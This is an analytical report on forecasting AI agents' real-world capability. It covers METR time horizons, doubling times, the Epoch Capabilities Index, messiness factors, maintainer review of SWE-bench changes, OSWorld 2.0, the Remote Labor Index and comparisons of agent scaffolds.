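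The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. Locating a horizon requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent fails. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents already complete most of it. Their horizons therefore lie near the edge of the data, where a few tasks or a technical choice can change the estimate substantially. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

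On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. A success curve fitted to coding tasks would therefore be too optimistic for tasks that need judgement.

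Analysts report three different doubling times because they start the trend line at different dates. All three in the table come from the January release of Time Horizon 1.1 by METR (2026). The last two columns are illustrative and assume a current horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6, which gives success rates today of 0.77 on a one-hour task and 0.23 on a 16-hour task.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | One-hour task after a year | 16-hour task after a year |
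|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days (about 4 months) | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The choice of trend hardly matters for short tasks, which agents will mostly complete on any of the three. For the 16-hour task, it changes the predicted success rate by 30 percentage points.

The seven-month doubling time covers the longest period, but for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 it uses horizons from the older suite of 170 tasks. The doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 use only the newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the first of these and none for the second. Both depend on the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the horizons of two early versions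 of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

ErnestScribbler tested how errors in the human times affect the analysis and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of starting date has a far larger effect. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

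A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how much the starting date can matter. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous leading model. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12 hours literally because the estimate's interval was so wide.

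For a central forecast, 131 days is the most defensible of the three doubling times. It uses one suite throughout, covers more models than the 89-day figure and has a published interval. The other two are reasonable fast and slow cases. All three cases assume a steady doubling time. If doublings instead get progressively faster, small differences in the acceleration largely determine the forecast. METR notes that in one set of timelines published by the AI Futures group, changing the acceleration setting can move the arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

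### When longer tasks are no harder

Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI's average success rate, on tasks of that length drawn from the distribution, is one half. A different distribution gives the same model a different horizon. METR reports, for example, that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times lower than on software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a visual computer-use horizon of 7 to 18 minutes. With β at 0.6, its success rate on a half-hour task would be 94% for software and between 23% and 39% for visual computer use. A forecast for office work therefore needs a separate h for each type of task.

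METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs by letting the data determine the relationship:

> logit p = α − βf(log₂ t)

In this version, α measures an AI's ability, and f is a flexible curve, the same for every AI, that converts human time into difficulty and never falls as tasks get longer. A second version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The statisticians repeatedly fitted both versions to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both scored better than a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of accuracy.

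The resulting curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In METR's suite, a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For an agent with a 10-minute horizon, the standard formula with a β of 0.6 predicts 74% success on 3-minute tasks and 28% on 30-minute tasks, but the real rates would be much closer together. This discrepancy mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the three fits are almost the same, so the standard formula can still be used to estimate their success rates on tasks within the tested range.

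The consequences for extrapolation are more serious. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, rescaled to METR's axis, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore show a trend in general ability on the suite, with human time as an approximate label.

That label is unsupported beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a steady rise in ability would extend the horizon from a day to a week very quickly. If they are much harder, perhaps because long projects need collaboration that METR's self-contained tasks leave out, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising. Extending the straight line assumes that neither will happen. A forecast for work that takes a person more than a few days should allow for both possibilities.

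### A broader index without a unit of time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is the main alternative to time horizons as an input trend. Like Nguyen and Fithian's second version, it uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates candidates' ability and question difficulty together. The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it does not depend on one suite's supply of long tasks.

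However, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. To turn a score into a success rate, a forecaster must know the task's difficulty on the same scale. The index provides this for its benchmarks but not for tasks such as processing a finance office's invoices. With a time horizon, the forecaster only has to time a person doing the task.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. Epoch estimates that ECI scores have grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under the rule of thumb, these rates imply that the horizon doubles every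 130 days and every 111 days, respectively. The first figure is almost identical to METR's 131 days, but this is weak confirmation because the rule comes from METR's horizons. Naam doubts that such conversions describe real work, where he finds far shorter horizons.

A single index also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The five-point rule would give Astra a horizon about a third longer than Fable's based on the overall scores, but about a third shorter based on the software scores. The rule was not meant for separate subjects, so these are only indications, but a forecaster who cares about software should start from the software score.

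The index is most useful for detecting changes of pace while the horizon suite is saturated. In a review of AI development at Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow (reported in Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). One developer's internal scores are not enough to set the central forecast, but they are a good reason to keep the 89-day case in the range.

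### Why 80% and 99% horizons need their own evidence

Some tasks are worth delegating only if the agent hardly ever fails. METR suggests a threshold of 98% or more for work where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. Rearranging the formula appears to give the task length for any required success rate q:

> t = h × 2^(−logit(q) ÷ β)

For a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6, the predicted task length is 48 minutes at 80% success and 71 seconds at 99%. With the same horizon and a β of 0.4, these lengths fall to 22 minutes and 5 seconds. The further q is from 50%, the more the predicted length depends on the slope β and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

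METR's 80% horizons come from the same fit and share this weakness. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot adjust to short and long tasks separately. If a new model improves on tasks that agents used to complete 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks. Metavert's listed values may show some of this effect. The 80% horizon is about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a sixth of its 50% horizon, and about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. The implied slope drops from 0.54 to 0.41, either because reliability has lagged behind or because the suite has too few long tasks to estimate the slope precisely.

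Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR result that favours the second explanation. One slope β shared by all AIs predicts unseen results better, on nearly every measure, than a separate slope for each. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use a common β, but this makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information about reliability.

METR considers it impossible to fit a 99% time horizon without much larger and better benchmarks. The fit would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Even then, an agent that truly fails 1% of the time would complete 300 independent tasks without a failure in about one attempt in 20. Faulty tasks are also a problem, because if 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero.

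Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, and METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability. If that is right and β is 0.6, a type of task that agents complete half the time today needs 2.3 doublings to reach 80% and another 5.3 to reach 99%. At 131 days per doubling, the first step would take about ten months and the second nearly two more years. Measurements support only the step to 80%, and a firm that needs 99% would learn more from running its agent on several hundred of its own tasks and checking every result than from this projection.

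## Why fixed test environments can overstate deployed capability

The success rates calculated so far come from tasks that somebody prepared for testing. Before an agent starts a benchmark task, the designers have put the files in place, opened the accounts, written instructions that a stranger can follow and programmed a check for whether the result passes. They also remove tasks that prove impossible. For the suite behind the original time horizons, Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

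A finance office that asks its agent to handle a supplier dispute has done none of this. The request may be one line long, half of the history may exist only in a colleague's memory, and the manager may judge the result by criteria that nobody wrote down.

### Sorting failures into access and competence

Some of these differences lower access and others lower competence. A forecaster who counts the same obstacle against both will underestimate what the agent can do. One way to sort them is to ask whether a skilled person could have finished the task with only the accounts, files and contacts that the agent had. If so, the failure was one of competence, and otherwise it was one of access.

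| In the test | In use | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Every login works | A permission is missing | Access |
| The files contain every fact needed | One fact exists only in the memory of someone the agent cannot ask | Access |
| The instructions point to the relevant facts | The facts are in old messages that the agent must think to open | Competence |
| The goal is clear and stays the same | The request is vague or changes halfway | Competence |
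| Software checks the result | A person judges it by unwritten standards | Competence |

Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 requests, 30 of them because it could not open the ledger. Access is then 0.7. Competence is 50 successes out of the 70 requests where it had access, or 0.71, rather than 0.5.

Correcting for missing context needs particular care because METR times newcomers on its tasks, which already allows for much of it. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, took five minutes to write simple comments in ten of METR's own files, while an outside contractor took 93. Three models with time horizons of 9 to 39 minutes failed the same task in about 30 attempts. Their failure seems to call for a large correction for context if the task is counted as five minutes long, but it is much less surprising if the task is counted as 93 minutes long.

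### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. In their tasks, software does all the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, single mistakes are seldom fatal, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this list as a reason not to read too much into the horizons.

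To estimate how much such differences matter, METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, such as whether an early mistake could be irreversible, whether the agent has to seek out information, or whether it lacks a way to check its answer. A task's score is the number of factors present. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

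Messier tasks had lower success rates than their length predicted, by about 8 percentage points for each additional messiness factor. This figure is hard to use as a correction. It may exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble AI models, and they expect it to fit much newer models less well. Extending the linear trend from a messiness score of 3.2 to 12 would also subtract 71 percentage points from every success rate, making any rate below 71% negative.

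A messier task can be easier for an agent. In a side experiment, METR took a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the report that held the answer from the task's wording. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the report's abbreviation, which did not match the file's real name, and then guessed.

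Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. Suppose a messy task is as hard for agents as a tidy one four times as long. At any date, agents' horizon on messy work would then be a quarter of their horizon on tidy work, and both would double at the same rate. Messy work would trail by two doublings, or about nine months if each takes 131 days.

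Errors in the growth rate affect a forecast much more than errors in the starting level. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, which put a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years. Their evidence for equal growth covers only software and research tasks with messiness scores of 8 or less, so it may not extend to the messiest work.

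### Automatic and human grading

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, accepts an agent's code if it passes a set of automated tests. A project's maintainers want more than that because they will have to maintain the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

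The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, others broke unrelated code, and a few did not fix the problem.

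METR doesn't treat this gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. How much to correct for the gap therefore depends on how much human help the forecast assumes. If reviewers can send work back once, the gap should be smaller.

The study was lenient in asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, since projects often require contributors to write them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) counted missing tests as a flaw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems that had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours, drawn from two large projects, and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its solutions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and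 three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

Zero acceptances in four reviews is weak evidence, because an agent whose passing solutions were acceptable 53% of the time would still fail four reviews in a row about one time in 20. The later study is a much better basis for a numerical correction.

Automatic grading can also be too harsh. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests written to validate one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected code for 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one of them, although METR had not chosen the 27 at random.

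### Computer use

Even a well-graded software test may be a poor guide to how well an agent can click through a supplier's website. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the horizon method to nine public benchmarks and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Computer-use horizons were growing at similar rates to the others but were about two years behind. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, a test of short desktop tasks, so it assumed a slope β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce each score. METR warns that this method can produce large errors.

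Scores on the original OSWorld tasks have since risen a great deal. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reported a little over 40% for the leading systems and about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later release of the test.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank charges and recovering employee details from an old report. An email that changes the task may arrive while the agent is working, and a simulated user can answer questions if the agent asks.

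Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8%. Only the completion rate belongs in p, and the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 18.2%).

The reasons for failure seem to have changed. The original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. On the new tasks, agents mostly managed the clicking and coding but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped final checks. Several of these problems resemble METR's messiness factors.

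Task length alone, rather than realism, could explain the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%. The new tasks are about 48 times longer, or 5.6 doublings. With β at 0.6, that lowers the logit from 1.62 to −1.73, or a success rate of 15%, so Opus 4.8 did slightly better than length would predict. A forecaster who has already entered the longer task time in the formula would count its effect twice by also subtracting this drop. The calculation is rough because it treats every task as having the median length and takes its slope from software. The results by length don't fit that slope well either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none of those longer than 163 minutes.

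Under the same rough assumptions, Opus 4.8 has a computer-use horizon of 13 minutes on the old test and 20 minutes on the new one. The older Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is 36 to 55 times as long. METR's estimate of the gap, made more than a year earlier, therefore still looks about right. A forecast that already uses a separate horizon for computer-use work doesn't need to be lowered again for the difference in domain.

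Different tools and graders can make OSWorld 2.0 scores hard to compare. *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the simulated user and for the parts of the scoring that need judgement. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a Qwen model for both, and in addition to the graphical interface it gave agents a command line, which most of the official baselines lacked. A higher score under those conditions could come from better tools, a more lenient grader or greater competence.

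### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether agents can deliver work that a client has already paid a person to do. It contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's own. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

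The best automation rate rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the record to Claude Fable 5 and reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Since Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, the June results on OSWorld 2.0 probably understate what the newest models can do there.

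These projects are closer to real work than most benchmark tasks, but they still come with a clear brief and the necessary files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on such tests would not mean AI could do whole digital jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index therefore measures competence and provides little evidence about access.

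The previous record, 4.17%, belonged to Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours. The formula predicts that it would succeed on about 51% of software tasks lasting 11.5 hours. The two success rates differ by 3.2 in log-odds, as if the model's horizon were about 40 times shorter. But the two sets of tasks also differ in domain, grading standard and scaffold, and all three contribute to this gap. A forecaster who adjusted for the whole gap and then made separate deductions for domain and grading would count many of the same failures twice.

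### A correction in log-odds

A cleaner estimate comes from matched tasks, where the same work is scored under both test and realistic conditions. The correction, δ, is the difference between the two success rates in log-odds:

> δ = logit(p in use) − logit(p in the test)

The forecaster adds δ to the logit from the time-horizon formula and converts the result back into a probability. Unlike subtracting percentage points, this always gives a rate between 0 and 1.

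METR's maintainer study gives enough information for a worked example. The maintainers reviewed 265 changes that had passed the automatic grader. Five models attempting 95 problems make 475 attempts, so the automatic pass rate was about 56%. Subtracting METR's average gap of 24 points leaves 32%. The logits of these two rates are 0.23 and −0.77, so δ is −1.0.

A δ of −1.0 lowers the logit from 1.2 to 0.2 for an agent with a 4-hour horizon on a one-hour task, so its success rate falls from 0.77 to 0.55. In the invented workplace, the success rate for software maintenance falls from 0.80 to 0.60, which lowers deployed capability from 29.1% to 25.4%. The other three rows stay the same because this evidence covers only software. The same δ is equivalent to removing 1.7 doublings of the horizon, so at 131 days per doubling it delays any given success rate by about seven months.

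This δ compares agents' work with human work, because METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. If the standard is instead that a maintainer accepts the first version, many human contributions would fail too. The unadjusted gap of 35 points then applies, and δ is −1.6. METR's time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 50 minutes under automatic grading and 8 minutes under maintainer review, give the same δ when β is 0.6.

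The result may not transfer to other kinds of work or to other software teams, since large open-source projects have unusually high standards. A firm could estimate its own δ by giving an agent 100 past tasks that the agent has permission to complete. An automatic check would score the results, and staff would then review them without seeing the scores. With rates like METR's, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.4, which is wide but more informative than a guess.

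### How to tell whether the gap is closing

METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This looks like a widening gap, but a constant δ can produce the same pattern. With δ fixed at −1.0, the gap in percentage points is widest in the middle of the scale:

| Test score | Rate after the correction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
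| 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 |

Between the oldest and newest models in METR's study, released about 15 months apart, the automatic pass rate rose from roughly 32% to 66%. A constant δ of −1.0 would have widened the gap by about 7 points over that period, or 6 a year. The rest of the slowdown METR reports is smaller than its standard error of 5.5 points. METR considers the evidence for slower growth weak, and the gap was narrowing in one of the three projects.

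A better test would run several generations of models on the same tasks, score every result under both conditions, and fit:

> logit p = θₘ + δR + γRT

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, R is 1 for the realistic condition and 0 for the test, and T is years since the oldest model's release. The gap starts at δ and changes by γ each year, so a positive γ means it is closing. The same reviewers should judge old and new models together, because their standards may otherwise drift. With 100 tasks per model, the change in the gap from one model to another would have a margin of error of about ±0.5, so a gap that shrank from −1.0 to −0.6 could easily go unnoticed. Using 400 tasks per model would halve the margin of error.

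The gap could plausibly widen because, as METR points out, developers can use any task with an automatic grader as a training environment. Scores on such tasks may therefore improve faster than scores on work that needs human judgement. The Remote Labor Index suggests otherwise. Its best score rose by 2.0 in log-odds in nine months. At a β of 0.6, that is equivalent to a doubling about every 80 days, compared with every 131 days in METR's trend. But the first score represents only six successful projects, and if there had been 12, growth would have roughly matched METR's trend.

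On this evidence, a constant δ is the best central assumption, though the gap can widen in a slower scenario. If δ became more negative by 0.3 a year, it would affect success rates as much as lengthening the doubling time from 131 days to 160.

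## Why fixed test environments can understate deployed capability

Messier tasks and stricter judges lower success rates outside the test, but other differences can raise them. A benchmark's designers keep the agent's tools and scaffold fixed so that scores from different dates stay comparable. Users have no reason to keep them fixed. A finance office, for example, can connect its agent to the supplier database, store notes on how earlier disputes ended, buy software built for invoices and let a clerk answer the agent's questions.

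Even light human help can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose an agent working alone gets each step of a task right 80% of the time. It will complete 41% of four-step tasks. If a clerk fixes half of the mistakes at each step, the success rate per step rises to 90% and the agent completes 66%.

### Better scaffolds and newly reachable systems

A scaffold that keeps better notes makes an agent more competent, while a new connector mainly increases its access. In the invented example below, an office receives 100 requests. With a benchmark's tools and scaffold, the agent can access everything it needs for 60 of them. The office then improves the scaffold, and later adds a payment tool that gives the agent the access it needs for 30 more.

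| Illustrative setup | Access | Success given access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tools and scaffold | 0.60 | 0.60 | 36 |
| Better scaffold, same tools | 0.60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Better scaffold and payment tool | 0.90 | 0.73 | 66 |

The better scaffold accounts for 9 of the 30 additional completed requests, and the payment tool accounts for the other 21. Success given access falls slightly in the last row because the agent completes only 70% of the requests that the payment tool makes accessible. A forecaster who takes p from a benchmark and measures access separately should correct p only for the better scaffold. Also raising p for the payment tool would count the tool twice, because the access measurement already includes it.

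Since benchmarks rarely include tasks that their own tools cannot complete, nearly all the published evidence concerns scaffolds.

### The compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to put such gains on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. The original papers used different benchmarks, so their results weren't comparable. The review converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

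1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same compute and measure again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Training Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. It did not improve significantly on translation, although it had a translator. The comparison with GPT-3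 is imperfect because the two models come from different families.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, partly because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so even a modest improvement is equivalent to a large increase in compute. In one case, about 200 times more training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. A better method of training the program that checks candidate solutions added 8 points, equivalent to roughly 8 times more training compute (200^(8/20) ≈ 8). The estimates are probably also inflated. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and some of the large models used for comparison had too little training for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

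The measure also doesn't separate competence from access. A calculator helps with sums that a careful person could do on paper, whereas a search engine may supply a fact the agent had no other way to obtain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the measure doesn't work for many agents. A model with no tools can't browse or run code however much compute goes into its training, so C′ does not exist. They proposed comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead.

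A single multiplier for scaffolding is hard to defend because researchers have found that the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. A forecaster also can't add the gains of 2023 to a current benchmark score, because developers now train models to call tools, and suites such as METR's already give agents tools and a loop for using them.

### Five comparisons of scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds, give longer time horizons than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a set of environments called Corral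 to vary model and scaffold independently in scientific work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records models' accuracy and cost under more than one scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

| Comparison | Models and tasks | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
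| METR | 2 models, METR's task suite | Developer's own scaffold or METR's | No significant difference in time horizon |
| Starace | 5 models, 139 questions, 3 attempts each | Structure of the loop and, for one scaffold, the tools | Gaps of 3 to 28 points between best and worst scaffold |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 models, 8 scientific domains, over 25,000 runs | Two simple loops | Scaffold accounts for 1.5% of explained variance |
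| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, 8 benchmarks | Mostly specialist scaffolds against one generalist | Scaffolds explain more variance than models; up to 100 times cheaper at equal accuracy |
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | How much earlier reasoning the model keeps | 62.7% or 99.9% |

METR's result is the best evidence against a large correction for software tasks. One of its standard scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping: it drew many random resamples of the data and recalculated both horizons each time. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code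 had run out of tokens, the units of text that models process, but allowing it four times as many barely changed the preliminary estimate.

The test could still have missed a moderate difference. METR considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5, would do better in Codex, but doubts that its time horizon would more than double. At the earlier slope (β = 0.6), one doubling raises a success rate by at most 15 percentage points. Two scaffolds can therefore have statistically indistinguishable time horizons while their success rates on tasks of medium difficulty differ by 10 points.

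Starace found the largest gap with Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The model scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. With a β of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, that gain would equal about ten months of progress in models.

That equivalence probably overstates the scaffold's effect. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by an error in Anthropic's interface, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds, the planner-actor-rater design and one that writes a full plan before acting, both had the same web search and text editor. Across both levels of difficulty, those two had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct for Opus, at 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds. Much of the gain may therefore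 have come from the tools, or from the explicit planning that both designs include.

Scaffolds with identical tools still produced different results. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% when it planned everything first and 75% with the planner-actor-rater design. Planning first was also cheaper, at $0.23 per correct answer compared with $0.41.

### What a puzzle benchmark left out

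GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in one ARC Prize harness than in another, although neither gave it access to a new system. In the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. In that harness, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

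Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

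GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of one game once it retained its reasoning and condensed old context. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives overall scores of 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and 38.3% with the two settings. The second score is nearly five times the first, but the title of OpenAI's paper refers to a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

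François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The same rule suits a forecast of deployed capability. The forecast should include any setting that every business can switch on, but an agent's results with a scaffold tuned to one set of puzzles are little evidence of how well it will process invoices.

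A trend line should use scores from a single harness. Reports of Astra's launch often compare its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Using 99.9% would attribute another 37 points to the newer model, although Sol could also have made part of that gain with the other harness.

### What would reconcile the results

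Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds hardly matter, while Gundlach and colleagues found that they matter more than models. Both findings are based on shares of variance, which depend on how much the options in a study differ. If one scaffold always scores 10 points higher than another, then in a study of two models 40 points apart, the scaffolds account for about 6% of the variance between the four combinations. If the models are only 5 points apart, the same scaffolds account for 80%.

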